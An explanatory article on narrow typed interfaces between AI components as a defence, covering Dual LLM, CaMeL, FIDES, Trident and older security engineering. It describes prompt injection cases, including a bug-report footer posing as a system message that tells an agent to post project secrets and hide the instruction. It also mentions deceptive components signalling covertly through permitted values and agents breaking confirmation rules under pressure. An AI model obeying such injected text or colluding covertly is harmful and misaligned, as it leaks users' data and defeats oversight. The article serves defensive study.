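# Narrow Typed Interfaces Between AI Components as Points of Verification

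## What a narrow typed interface is

Many AI systems consist of several parts that send messages to one another. One language model (a neural network trained to produce text) may read documents while another decides what to do about them, and ordinary programs then carry out the decision. According to *VST* (2026), a proposal for auditable messages between financial AI agents, the models in such systems mostly exchange free-form text, although developers often impose a fixed format on individual hand-offs. A narrow typed interface replaces the text with small structured messages, such as a yes or no, one choice from a fixed list, or a number within a range. Limiting the possible messages is meant to make a system easier to monitor and to let engineers prove things about it that they could not prove if its parts exchanged prose. The idea predates language models and comes from software engineering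 and computer security. Aircraft, robots and self-driving cars use related designs.

### A scheduling assistant in two halves

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant built to arrange meetings by email. One model reads the email thread and can do nothing else of consequence. Another model can read and change the user's calendar but never sees the emails. The email model passes the calendar model a list of suggested times, each chosen from a fixed set of slots. The simulated calendars had 63 one-hour slots, covering 8:00 to 17:00 each day from Sunday to Saturday. The calendar model compares the list with the user's commitments, then either proposes other times, which a separate email-writing model turns into a reply, or ends the exchange and enters the meeting.

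The split guards against prompt injection, an attack in which text that a model reads as data contains instructions that the model follows. Here a correspondent attacks by answering the invitation with a request for the user's whole calendar, including private event descriptions. The attack often worked on a single model that could see both the emails and the calendar, but it never worked on the split version.

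A component is a separately run part of such a system. It can be a model, one instance of a model with its own working text, or an ordinary program. Security researchers call the email model the quarantined model because it handles untrusted text and cannot act, and they call the calendar model, which can act, the privileged model. The interface is the only permitted path for messages between two components. If the quarantined model could also write to a file that the privileged model later opened, the list of slots would not limit what it could send. A type is the set of values that a message, or one field of it, may take (in this case, the 63 slots). A schema is a machine-readable description of a message's fields and their types.

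The only free text that passes through the system is a description of the meeting, including its location and purpose. The quarantined model writes it, and the assistant copies it into the calendar entry without showing it to the privileged model. The description can therefore mislead the user who reads it later, but it can't affect what the privileged model does.

The trusted code is the small conventional program that checks and passes messages, ensuring that only slots reach the privileged model. The guarantee holds only if this program is correct. Jacob and colleagues use the structured-output feature that most model providers offer for this job, so their system also requires trusting the provider's software. A monitor is a program, model or person that inspects messages while the system runs. For the scheduling assistant, it could be a ten-line script that raises an alarm when the same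 slot comes up five times in a row, or a secretary who reads the messages on a printout.

Formal verification means a mathematical proof that a system meets a stated property for every input the property covers. In the example, one could plausibly try to prove that the privileged model receives only a list of slots, whatever the emails contain and whatever the quarantined model makes of them. This property concerns the trusted code, so the proof can leave out the neural networks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) takes this approach with a small programming language for agents. Its proofs cover the interpreter, which is the program that calls the model, and Lean, software that verifies proofs step by step, has checked them. Every agent written in the language then inherits the guarantee. Nobody has a comparable proof that an assistant books the meeting its user wanted, and it is hard to see how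 to state that property precisely.

### Measuring narrowness

An interface is narrow when it allows few possible messages. Its capacity is usually measured in bits. A choice among N values carries at most log₂ N bits, so each extra bit doubles the number of possible messages. *Trident* (2026), a design for agents whose plans have to depend on untrusted text, applies this formula to the number of values each field's schema allows, then adds the results to get the capacity of the whole message.

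A message with three fields (a true/false value, one of five choices, and an integer from 0 to 999) has 2 × 5 × 1,000 = 10,000 possible values, or about 13.3 bits (1 + 2.3 + 10.0). At one millisecond per message, a tester can check them all in ten seconds. If the message is instead a text of 200 characters, about two lines of email, and each character is one of 95 printable ones, there are 95²⁰⁰ possible texts. That number has 396 digits and corresponds to 200 × log₂ 95, or about 1,314 bits, so testing every text is infeasible.

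The bits in a list are harder to count. A single slot in the scheduling example carries just under 6 bits. If the schema allows up to three slots, in any order and with repeats, there are 254,080 possible lists, or about 18 bits. If it instead requires distinct slots in calendar order, the count falls to 41,728, or 15.3 bits. The 2.6-bit difference comes from the sender's freedom to order and repeat slots, which has nothing to do with anyone's availability. A canonical form, which prescribes a single way to write each meaning, removes that freedom. If the schema sets no limit on the length of the list, even the canonical form allows every subset of the 63 slots, which is 63 bits. *Trident* counts the bits in list lengths, optional fields and ordering whenever the schema leaves them open, or else hides them from the receiver. Jacob and colleagues let the quarantined model choose how many slots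 to send, but cap the length of arrays at a small number.

These figures are worst cases. An honest sender that almost always answers "no" conveys far less than one bit per answer. But the worst case is the relevant one if an attacker may control the sender. Capacity also adds up across messages. Twenty of the 13.3-bit messages can carry about 266 bits, enough for 40 characters of text, and a component that may send narrow messages without limit can eventually convey a large amount of information.

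### Typed, narrow, meaningful

An interface is typed if its designer has fixed the form of the messages, narrow if few messages are possible, and meaningful if each value has a known interpretation. People often confuse these properties, but an interface can have any one of them without the other two.

| Message | Typed | Narrow | Meaningful | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An integer of any size in an undocumented field called "code" | yes | no | no | unlimited |
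| One raw byte with no agreed format | no | yes | no | 8 bits |
| A 200-character remark in English | no | no | yes | up to 1,314 bits |
| A form with sender, date and a free-text body | yes | no | yes | unlimited |
| One of 512 codes that two neural networks settled on in training | yes | yes | no | 9 bits |
| One of 63 meeting slots | yes | yes | yes | 6 bits |

The form with a free-text body is less strict than it looks, because its typed envelope does not limit what the body can contain. A program can use the envelope to route the message and identify what sort of message it is. Agent communication languages such as KQML and FIPA-ACL wrapped messages in typed envelopes decades ago, and *VST* describes two current standards, the Model Context Protocol and the Agent2Agent protocol, as a revival of the practice.

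An integer of unlimited size can carry text. One with 396 digits can encode any 200-character text, which a receiver could recover by decoding it. Jacob and colleagues permit four types (integers, floating-point numbers, true/false values and choices from a list that the designer has vetted) because, they argue, an instruction needs free text and none of these types can hold it. For an integer of unlimited size, this is true only as long as the receiver treats it as a number. In practice their designs mostly avoid the problem. When their shopping agent reads a product review, for example, the quarantined model returns two scores from 0 to 10. They cap arrays for much the same reason, to prevent "decoding attacks". The protection comes from limiting the range, which a schema does not do just by declaring a field an integer.

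The meaning of a message depends on an agreement outside it. *Internal Interfaces Are a High-Priority Interpretability Target*, an essay on the inner structure of neural networks, describes a customer and a sculptor who number all the possible statues and then exchange only numbers. This works only while both use the same numbering. Jacob and colleagues faced the same problem in a bug-fixing agent whose quarantined model identifies a suspect file by its position in a sorted list of the project's files. They build the table that maps positions to file names before the run begins. If someone added a file and renumbered the list during the run, the same integer would point to a different file and still pass a type check. The essay also argues that the modules inside a trained network probably develop their own consistent message formats, which people would have to decipher. Until then, a monitor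 on such a channel could confirm that a message was well formed but could not determine what it meant.

A known meaning is also no guarantee of truth. "Friday, 15:00" is perfectly clear and may be a lie.

### From few messages to a bounded effect

The central argument has four steps. First, a designer makes the set of possible messages small. Second, people and programs can check a small set. The trusted code can test whether a message belongs to it, and a reviewer can go through the values and remove any that should never pass. Third, the receiver becomes checkable too, because a tester can try every message on it or a proof can cover them all. Fourth, if the receiver behaves acceptably on every permitted message, a faulty sender can do only bounded damage through that interface, whatever its fault.

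The step to a checkable receiver is the weakest. The calendar model's response depends on the calendar as well as the message, and a language model that picks its words partly at random may treat the same slot differently from one run to the next. Testing it on all 63 slots therefore shows only how it behaves with one calendar, one history and one set of random choices. A conventional program with little memory is much better suited to exhaustive checking than a second language model.

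*Trident* bounds the effect of untrusted text without checking the receiving model. An administrator gives each task two budgets in bits: β for answers drawn from untrusted text, and σ for incidental signals, such as the fact that an action failed. A conventional program deducts every answer from the budget before the planning model sees it. If the trusted inputs, random choices and user's decisions are fixed, an attacker who writes the untrusted text can cause at most 2^(β+σ) different sequences of visible steps. With both budgets at zero, there is exactly one sequence. The bound holds because a deterministic process that receives one of N messages can do at most N different things, though the proof also has to handle queries that depend on earlier answers. The proof is checked in Lean and does not assume that any model behaves well. It does assume that there is no other path into the planning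 model, and the count excludes the contents of sealed text, such as the body of an email that the planner sends without reading.

The number of possible outcomes doesn't measure how bad they are. A one-bit answer can do harm if it decides whether to wire money. In *Trident*'s running example, an agent has to pay a caterer's invoice that arrived by email. It asks the quarantined model whether the email contains an invoice and which of three vendors on file sent it, which allows six possible answers, or about 2.6 bits. A forged email can still make the model pick the wrong vendor. A separate rule keeps the money from going to a stranger by allowing only one payment, of at most $5,000, to an account in the company's vendor records. The small type makes the list of bad outcomes short enough for somebody to write such a rule, and that is probably a more useful way to think about the final step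 than counting outcomes.

### Two threats

The argument is meant to address two dangers. One is outside text that misleads a sound model, as in the calendar attack. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) applies typed answers to agents that browse the web. It assumes the worst case, in which an attacker can dictate a model's entire output once the model has read the attacker's text. Under that assumption, security cannot depend on how well the model resists manipulation. Jacob and colleagues concede that misinformation remains possible, because an attacker could still persuade the quarantined model to pass on valid values that are irrelevant or misleading.

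The other danger is the model itself, which may be unreliable or deceptive even without an attacker. Unreliability is easy to observe. *Concordat* (2026) tested customer-service agents on airline bookings, with simulated customers who pressed them to skip a required confirmation. The standard agent broke the rule in 26% of tasks with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and in 23% of runs with Anthropic's Haiku, and the benchmark's scoring missed most of these violations. When the surrounding software limited the model at each turn to the moves the protocol allowed, the violations stopped and task success remained comparable. These models are fairly old, and newer ones may well need less restraint, but the protocol's guarantee does not depend on which model is used.

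Deception is harder to handle, because the assumption of Nikolić and colleagues covers it only if the receiver is honest. An honest receiver that is safe against a sender controlled by an attacker is also safe against a sender with bad aims of its own. But two deceptive components that share a code could use an ordinary time slot as a signal, which is an instance of what the computer scientist Butler Lampson named the confinement problem. *Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents* (2026) shows that a fixed schema and a canonical form remove many, but not all, of the hiding places for such signals. Deceptive components are also one of the concerns behind proposals, such as Eric Drexler's, to build advanced AI from separated parts.

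### Older roots

Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, compared two ways of dividing a small program that produces an alphabetical index. In the conventional division, each processing step was a module and every module depended on how the text was stored in memory, so changing the storage format meant changing every module. In the alternative, each module hid one design decision from the others, and its interface revealed as little as possible about how it worked inside. Parnas called this criterion information hiding. One benefit was that a person could study the system one module at a time, which is close to what a verifier wants.

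Parnas, however, was trying to make programs easy to change, not to guard against hostile senders, and the two aims can conflict. He criticised his own design for prescribing the order of a list, because this needlessly restricted how later programmers could build the module. For security, the schema should prescribe the order, because a dishonest sender can otherwise use it to encode a signal.

Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out design principles that the AI proposals follow almost point by point. Least privilege means that every program has only the powers its job requires. This limits the damage from an error, reduces the number of programs to audit after a misuse, and gives a reason for where to put firewalls. Complete mediation requires a check on every access. Economy of mechanism keeps the protective code small enough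 to inspect line by line, which is necessary because ordinary use will not reveal its flaws.

Their principle of fail-safe defaults explains why a type differs from a filter. A type lists what may pass and blocks everything else, while a filter searches messages for signs of an attack and lets the rest through. A mistake in a list of permissions tends to block something legitimate, so users soon complain, but a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through and may go unnoticed for a long time.

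## How a message is forced into its type

A language model asked for one of 63 meeting slots will usually name one, but nothing in the model itself stops it from adding a sentence or inventing a 64th slot. Designers therefore enforce the list of permitted messages at two points. Constrained decoding blocks every token that would break the format while the model is writing. A validator in the trusted code then rejects any finished message that does not fit its type.

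### Masking the next token

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000. At each step it computes a score for every token. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The software then draws the next token at random according to these probabilities.

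Constrained decoding acts after the model scores the possible next tokens and before one is drawn. *Earley-Driven Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Structured Decoding* (2025) describes a version that sets the score of every illegal token to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a probability of zero. Because softmax divides by the total, the probabilities of the legal tokens increase so that they add up to one. If A is the set of legal tokens, a legal token a that had probability p(a) now has probability p(a) / Σ p(b), where the sum runs over every b in A.

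The set A, which engineers call the mask, depends on what the model has already written. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual way to compute it. The software first translates the schema into a grammar, in the simplest case a regular expression, which is a pattern describing all permitted strings. It then turns the pattern into a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that moves from one to another as it reads. For each state, it lists the tokens that can come next in a permitted message. The software does this once per schema, so finding each mask while the model writes takes a single table lookup.

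Suppose a model must answer an expense claim with "approve", "reject" or "refer". The grammar is one rule with three alternatives. Suppose also that "approve" is one token, while "reject" splits into "re" and "ject", and "refer" into "re" and "fer". The automaton has a start state, a state after "re", and a final state where the model can only stop. Without a mask, the model would begin with "The" 50% of the time, "re" 30% and "approve" 10%. The first mask leaves only "re" and "approve", which rescale to 75% and 25%. After "re", the unmasked model would continue with "view" (making "review") 60% of the time, "ject" 24% and "fer" 16%. The second mask removes "view", and the other two rescale to 60% and 40%.

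| Answer | Probability without a mask | Share among the three answers | Probability with the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| approve | 10% | 45% | 25% |
| reject | 7.2% | 33% | 45% |
| refer | 4.8% | 22% | 30% |

The last two columns differ. Of the three permitted answers, the model gave "approve" the highest probability, yet the masked model most often writes "reject". At the first step, "re" kept all the probability of "review", which is not permitted, and at the second step that probability went to "reject" and "refer". Researchers have found this distortion in general, according to the survey of earlier work in *ATLAS-RTC* (2026). Every answer still has the right form, so no check of the form could detect that the mask had changed the verdict. An easy fix in this example is to make each answer a single token, such as A, B or C, because the rescaled probabilities then equal the model's own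 shares.

### What current engines can do

Open-source engines such as XGrammar, SynCode and Outlines implement masking. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) point out in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* that model-serving engines already use it to format tool calls. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) includes OpenAI's structured output in the same family of methods.

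Speed is no longer much of an obstacle. A finite automaton can't keep track of unlimited nesting, such as lists inside lists to any depth, so richer grammars need a parser with a stack, a memory of the brackets still open. Checking a large vocabulary against that stack at every step is slow. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) combines the conditions for all tokens into a single classifier before generation starts, so the engine examines the stack only once per step, however large the vocabulary is. This method computes masks up to 700 times faster than earlier ones for programming languages, and up to 30 times faster for JSON (a common text format for structured data) that must follow a schema. The model then writes almost as fast as it would without constraints. Preparing the classifier takes time, so the method is worthwhile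 only if the same grammar is used often enough.

Coverage is patchier. *ATLAS-RTC* cites JSONSchemaBench, a benchmark of schemas from real software, as evidence that models still don't reliably satisfy such schemas, even with constraints. Failures can still occur when a mask blocks illegal tokens, because an engine may not support every feature of a schema language, and a model that reaches its length limit partway through a message leaves a fragment. The guarantee in *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) therefore covers only completed strings from an exact engine.

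A mask can also block too much. When a JSON schema is active, the mask blocks the special tags that many open models use to call tools, so the model may be unable to look something up before it answers. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) examines this conflict. A designer can avoid it by letting the model work freely first and applying the schema only to the final message. Strict formats may also somewhat reduce the quality of the model's reasoning.

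### Why a validator is still needed

The decoding engine often runs inside a provider's service, where the system's designer can't inspect it. Even an open engine is a large program tuned for speed, so it is a poor choice for trusted code. An attacker who controls the sending machine can also skip the engine and put any bytes on the channel. The validator therefore has to sit outside the sender, on the only path to the receiver, and check every message as if no engine had constrained it.

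Most of the checks are routine. The security manual of GCSB, New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, gives examples for data that crosses between networks: numeric fields contain only numbers, other fields stay within a defined character set, content has an acceptable length, and XML documents (a structured text format) match a strictly defined schema. For systems classified Confidential or above, the manual requires agencies to validate all data that passes through a content filter and block whatever fails.

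For the scheduling assistant, the validator could be a dozen lines of code. It would reject a list of more than three slots and any slot number outside 0 to 62. It would also require each number to be larger than the one before, which rules out repeats and enforces the canonical order. If the assistant arranged several meetings at once, the message would also need a meeting number, and the validator would check whether that meeting was still open.

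The last check differs from the others because its result depends on the current state of the world. A schema written in advance can require a meeting number to be an integer, but it can't specify which meetings exist today. A designer can move part of this check into the decoder. In one design that Costa and colleagues describe, the software stores the results of tool calls under variable names, and the model refers to a result by its name without reading it. Constrained decoding can ensure that the model writes only names that exist at that moment, provided the software updates the grammar as variables appear. A record can still disappear after the model writes a message and before the software uses it, or it may belong to somebody else, so the trusted code should check again just before acting.

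*LLM-X* (Lorenzoni, Alencar and Cowan, 2026) puts the validator in a gateway between personal assistants that negotiate for their users. The gateway checks each sender's identity, compares the message with its schema and limits how many messages each sender can send. With 12 agents and the least demanding negotiation policy, average delays in two-minute tests were 5 to 7 milliseconds, which is negligible compared with the time a language model takes to answer. The agents were scripted Python programs, so the tests measured the system's overhead but not its resistance to a hostile model.

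### Simple grammars and decidable questions

A validator reads hostile input, so it is itself a target. In *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity* (2011), Sassaman, Patterson, Bratus and Shubina built a general argument on this fact. Their approach, now known as language-theoretic security, treats a program's valid inputs as a formal language and its input-handling code as a machine that recognises that language. An exploit is an input that makes the machine compute something its designers did not expect. The attacker is in effect programming the machine, and can do more with one that has more computational power.

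They draw two rules from this. The first is to make the input language no more complex than the job requires, and the parser no more powerful than the language requires. In a system with several components, the sender, validator and receiver must all interpret a message in the same way, so the second rule is to choose a language for which someone can check that they do.

Whether anyone can check this depends on the class of grammar. A question is decidable if some algorithm always finishes with the correct answer. Linguists and computer scientists rank grammars by the machine needed to recognise them, from a finite automaton up to a general-purpose computer. The standard results are as follows.

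| Class of grammar | Typical format | Is this message valid? | Does the grammar allow any message at all? | Do two grammars allow the same messages? | Does one grammar allow everything another does? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | fixed-length form | decidable | decidable | decidable | decidable |
| Deterministic context-free | nested JSON | decidable | decidable | decidable | undecidable |
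| Context-free in general | ambiguous nested language | decidable | decidable | undecidable | undecidable |
| Context-sensitive | length field with no upper limit | decidable | undecidable | undecidable | undecidable |
| Unrestricted | input that can express any computation | undecidable | undecidable | undecidable | undecidable |

A language is deterministic if a parser with a stack can read it without guessing. This is stricter than being unambiguous, though Sassaman and colleagues mistakenly equate the two. Even-length palindromes have an unambiguous grammar, but a parser reading from left to right has to guess where the middle is.

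The final column matters for validators because a designer wants to know whether the receiver can handle every message the validator accepts. No algorithm can decide this for every pair of deterministic context-free grammars. The question is decidable if the validator's grammar is regular, which is a good reason to forbid unlimited nesting in messages even when the receiver could handle it.

Limits on size help in the same way. *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory*, the longer report by Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues (2011), classes formats with length fields as at least context-sensitive, because one part of the message determines the structure of another. Strictly, this applies only to lengths without an upper limit. A one-byte length field has 256 possible values, so a finite automaton can have a branch for each. Any interface with finitely many messages is regular, and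 if there are only 10,000, a tester can compare two parsers on every message without using formal language theory.

Two parsers may accept exactly the same messages and still read them differently. The longer report gives an example involving the certificates that browsers use to confirm a website's identity. An attacker could request a certificate for a name made up of "www.paypal.com", an invisible null character and ".badguy.com". The issuing authority would read the full name, see that it belonged to badguy.com, and sign the certificate. Some browsers stopped reading at the null character and took the certificate as proof that they had reached PayPal. Both programs accepted the name as valid, so checking that two parsers accept the same messages is not enough. Sassaman and colleagues propose comparing the full structures that the parsers build from the same input.

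The decidability results also apply only to grammars. No algorithm can determine in general which grammar a hand-written parser in a general-purpose language implements. Sassaman and colleagues recommend generating parsers from a grammar and using the same grammar on both sides. Patterson's Dejector, a 2005 tool that protects databases against malicious queries, worked this way. It took PostgreSQL's grammar and deleted every rule that a list of known good queries did not use. Rival tools used a generic grammar for the query language, so an attacker could look for queries that the tool and the database parsed differently. But Dejector depended on one particular version of PostgreSQL's parser.

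For messages between AI components, a simpler remedy is for the validator to extract the values, discard the original text and write a new message in canonical form. For example, a sender might include the field "vendor" twice so that the validator checks the first copy and the receiver uses the second, but the new message contains only one copy.

### Transform, break, verify

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) applied much the same thinking in its pattern for safely importing data, which is for organisations that bring files from untrusted networks into sensitive ones. Office documents are too complicated to verify directly, so the pattern first converts them into a simple format and then checks the form and content of the result. *Secure UK government networks & systems*, a brochure from Glasswall, which sells equipment for this purpose, describes these steps.

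A protocol break separates the two networks. Nexor's *Secure Delivery of a Payload* explains it with a "catcher" and a "thrower". The outside system connects to the catcher, which extracts the payload and hands it to the thrower. The thrower then opens its own connection to the inside system. No network connection runs all the way through, so an attack hidden in the connection's headers has to defeat the catcher first. Nexor assumes that a capable attacker may compromise the catcher and use it to attack the thrower. Where data only needs to flow one way, a data diode, which physically cannot carry signals back, can separate the catcher from the thrower.

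The pattern puts the difficult work in the converter, where failure matters least. The converter must handle every oddity of a complex file format and will probably have bugs, but even if an attacker takes it over, everything it sends must still pass a verifier that parses only the simple format. A quarantined model that reads an email and fills in a form plays the same role as the converter. Glasswall converts in software and verifies on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuits engineers configure for one task. Sassaman and colleagues had suggested such chips for parsing because they can provide exactly as much computing power as a format needs, leaving none for an attacker.

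The NCSC is now retiring the pattern in its original form. In 2026 it published new guidance on cross-domain architecture, the design of data flows between areas with different levels of trust. According to Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance*, new patterns for import and export will gradually replace the old ones. NCSC's *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) warns against expecting a single appliance between two networks to eliminate risk, and the agency now asks designers to plan the data's whole path as a pipeline. The NCSC still prefers simple formats. In 2026 it also issued guidance with agencies in several countries that advises operators of industrial plants to simplify the instructions they send into control networks so that they can be inspected, as Waterfall Security's *How to Apply the NCSC/CISA 2026 Guidance* reports.

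### Verified filters on an unmanned aircraft

The most thorough example comes from CASE, a programme run by DARPA, the US Department of Defense's research agency. In *Cyber Assured Systems Engineering at Scale*, Cofer, Amundson and colleagues (2022) describe how they hardened the mission computer of a surveillance drone. The original software had four parts: a radio link to the ground station, a mission planner, a program that split flight plans into waypoints, and a connection to the flight controller. Analysis tools identified the ground station and the planner as the main sources of attack. The planner was old software that ran on Linux and could not realistically be verified.

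The engineers left the planner unchanged and put filters around it. Three filters check messages arriving by radio, and a fourth lets only well-formed flight plans pass from the planner to the waypoint program. Each filter has a contract, which states what a component assumes and what it guarantees. These filters assume nothing about their input and guarantee that whatever they pass on is well formed. This makes them useful against an attacker, who could violate any assumption about the input.

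A tool called SPLAT then generates the filter's code from the contract and proves that the two have the same meaning. The code is in CakeML, a programming language whose compiler has been proved correct, so the proofs extend from the contract to the machine instructions. The components run on seL4, a small operating-system kernel that has been proved to let programs communicate only through the channels the designers set up.

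A correct filter is useless if messages can go around it. Besides the proof of the code, the assurance case, a structured argument that links each safety claim to its evidence, must therefore show that the filter is still in the right place after later design changes, that its specification serves the intended purpose, and that no other path in the design bypasses it. A separate check proves that the kernel's configuration contains every connection in the design and no others. The need to rule out other paths may be the project's most useful lesson for language-model agents, whose messages can bypass a schema through a shared file.

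Cofer and colleagues also tried the tools on the avionics of a CH-47F military helicopter, to which they added a wireless network for tablet computers. Engineers with no previous experience of formal methods did most of the work, and finished on time and within budget. But the chain of proof had gaps, because nobody had updated the seL4 proofs for the helicopter's processor and programmers wrote the network adapters by hand. DARPA (2025) concedes that complexity kept formally verified software from wide use in the defence industry until recently, but considers the tools ready for mainstream practice.

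### Valid but false

None of these checks establishes that a message is true or harmless. SMACCMPilot, a drone autopilot that researchers built with similar methods, accepted only authenticated commands in the correct format. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) notes that this offers no protection if the protocol contains a well-formed command that can harm the aircraft. The CASE drone partly addresses this problem with a monitor that raises an alert when a flight plan enters a forbidden zone. The monitor covers only a hazard that its designers anticipated, and a plan that avoids every forbidden zone can still lead to the wrong place.

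A designer can sometimes limit the effect of false messages by combining them with true ones. In the shopping agent that Jacob and colleagues built, the privileged model receives the median of the scores that the quarantined model assigns to a product's reviews, along with the number of reviews. Suppose five honest reviews score 7, 7, 8, 8 and 9, and an attacker adds four fakes that score 0. The mean falls from 7.8 to 4.3, but the median falls only from 8 to 7. The protection holds as long as most reviews are honest, which Jacob and colleagues consider a realistic assumption. It is less safe for a product with only three reviews, because two fakes would be a majority.

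A free-text field leaves the sender much more freedom. *Decode-Time Grammars* measures the freedom that a mask leaves by adding up the base-2 logarithm of the number of legal tokens at each step. In the expense example, writing "approve" takes one choice between two tokens, or 1 bit, and "reject" takes two such choices, or 2 bits. In a field for free remarks, almost every token is legal, so each one can add as much as 16.6 bits with a vocabulary of 100,000. A few dozen tokens are enough for a set of instructions to the receiving model. Even if a filter removed everything resembling an instruction, the sender could still hide a signal in its choice of wording.

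The language-theoretic argument does not predict this danger, because free text is as simple as a formal language can be. A single-state automaton recognises the set of all strings, and its parser is trivial to verify. The danger arises when a language model reads the verified string as English. If a system needs free text, the trusted code has to pass it along without letting the privileged model read it, as the scheduling assistant does with a meeting's description.

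## Typed channels against hostile text

Keeping free text away from a model that can act is mainly a defence against prompt injection. Most designs researchers have proposed since 2023 are meant to let useful information through but block instructions.

### Orders and data in one string

A language model receives its instructions and its data as a single string. Jacob and colleagues write this as F(p‖d), where F is the model, p is the developer's prompt, d is outside data appended by the software, and ‖ joins the two strings. The model has no reliable way to tell which part it should obey. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), Simon Willison recalls that he named attacks exploiting this weakness "prompt injection" after SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form becomes part of a database command. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent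 Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) notes that a processor can mark a region of memory as data so that nothing in it runs as code, whereas a language model chooses its next action from everything in its context, whoever wrote it.

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes a typical attack on an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub. The attacker files a report about a build that fails on a Mac and adds a footer marked as a system message. In the footer, the attacker claims that the user has authorised access to the project's secrets and tells the agent to read the file that holds them, post the contents as a public comment and not mention the instruction.

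Recent models resist many such attacks unaided. Cheng and Tsao (2026), in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, replayed 22,899 distinct attacks from a public contest against OpenAI's gpt-5-mini with no defence, and 2.83% worked. But resistance seems to depend on what the attacker asks for. Jacob and colleagues added two sentences to bug reports, politely requesting an extra file with a meaningless name, and an agent running GPT-5.2 created the file in 98.9% of runs. The contest attacks tried to make an assistant send unauthorised email, which presumably looks more suspicious. Willison considers even a 99% detection rate a failing grade in security, because attackers will look for the other 1%.

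A more basic problem with filtering text for attacks is that the filter has to interpret the text before judging it. Only another language model can do that, and the same text may mislead that model too. *Confused ChatGPT* (2026) describes this problem in a study of how one ChatGPT app can poison the context of another. In an operating system such as Android, by contrast, programs exchange typed messages, and a monitor can check each message's type, fields and permissions against a fixed policy without knowing what the message means.

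### Names in place of text: the Dual LLM pattern

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) introduced the split between a privileged and a quarantined model. Suppose a user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model requests the email, and a conventional program called the controller fetches it and stores it under the name $VAR1. The privileged model receives only this name and requests a summary of $VAR1. The controller then passes the email's text to the quarantined model, stores the output as $VAR2 and notifies the privileged model that the summary is ready. The privileged model writes a line for the user that contains the name $VAR2, and the controller replaces the name with the summary when it displays the line.

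These names are opaque variables, which the privileged model can pass around without being able to read what they stand for. The untrusted email goes to the quarantined model, and only names generated by the controller cross to the privileged one. An instruction in the email can corrupt the summary but can't reach a model with tools.

The drawback is that the privileged model can't base a decision on anything in the email. Willison allowed one exception from the start. If the quarantined model sorts text into a fixed set of categories, the controller can verify that the answer is one of them and pass it to the privileged model. Later typed designs extend this exception.

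Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. The user is also still exposed, because an attacker who hijacks a summary could trick them into pasting private data into the attacker's website.

### A plan written in advance: CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a more serious gap, described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). In their example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps without reading the notes, and the quarantined model extracts the address from them. If an attacker has written in the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address.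 The assistant will then send the document to the wrong person, because the attacker changed the data used by the plan without changing the plan.

The CaMeL system has the privileged model write the whole plan as a program, in a restricted version of Python, before any untrusted content arrives. Willison illustrates this with a request to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about a meeting. The program fetches the email, uses a quarantined model to extract the address with a schema that accepts only an email address, and sends the reminder to that address.

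A custom interpreter runs the program and attaches capabilities to every value, which are tags that record where the value came from and who may read it. The address came from the email, so its tags mark it as untrusted. The policy for sending mail requires a trusted recipient, so the interpreter can stop and prompt the user if the address isn't already known.

The attacker's address passes the schema check because it is a valid email address. The tag catches it by recording who could have influenced the value, which no description of the value's form can show. The schema only guarantees that the next step receives an address rather than a paragraph.

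In CaMeL, untrusted text enters the quarantined model and extracted values cross into the program's variables, but nothing returns to the planning model, so an attacker can't add a step. CaMeL can also use a small quarantined model on the user's own computer, in which case the company that hosts the planning model never sees the user's documents.

"Defeating Prompt Injections by Design" acknowledges that its approach does not solve prompt injection. Somebody has to write and maintain the policies, and users who face too many approval requests start to click yes without reading. Planning in advance also works badly for some jobs. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an assistant to complete the tasks due today in a to-do app, which the assistant can't plan without first reading the list.

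Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, reviews six designs by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, including one way to let content affect an action. In this design, an agent has to find this month's invoices among many files and send them to the accounting department. A separate quarantined model reads each file and returns only true or false. A hostile file can affect whether it is sent to the accountants, but it can't affect the verdict on any other file.

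### FIDES: labels with types in them

FIDES, a system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, turns such exceptions into a general rule. It uses information-flow control, which attaches a security label to each piece of data and restricts where the data may go based on that label.

A basic FIDES label marks integrity as trusted (T) or untrusted (U) and confidentiality as public (L, for low) or secret (H, for high). The labels form a lattice, so any two have a join, which is the lowest label at least as high as both. Trusted is below untrusted and public is below secret, so joining (T, H) with (U, L) gives (U, H). Anything the system derives from a trusted secret text and an untrusted public one is therefore untrusted and secret. The confidentiality part can also be a list of permitted readers. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan another, only Bob and Carol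 may read a text that draws on both.

The planner, FIDES's privileged model, also has a label, which is the join of the labels of everything in its context. Before each tool call, conventional code checks the labels against a policy. One policy allows a consequential action only if the action's label is trusted. Another allows a message to be sent only if every recipient may read its contents.

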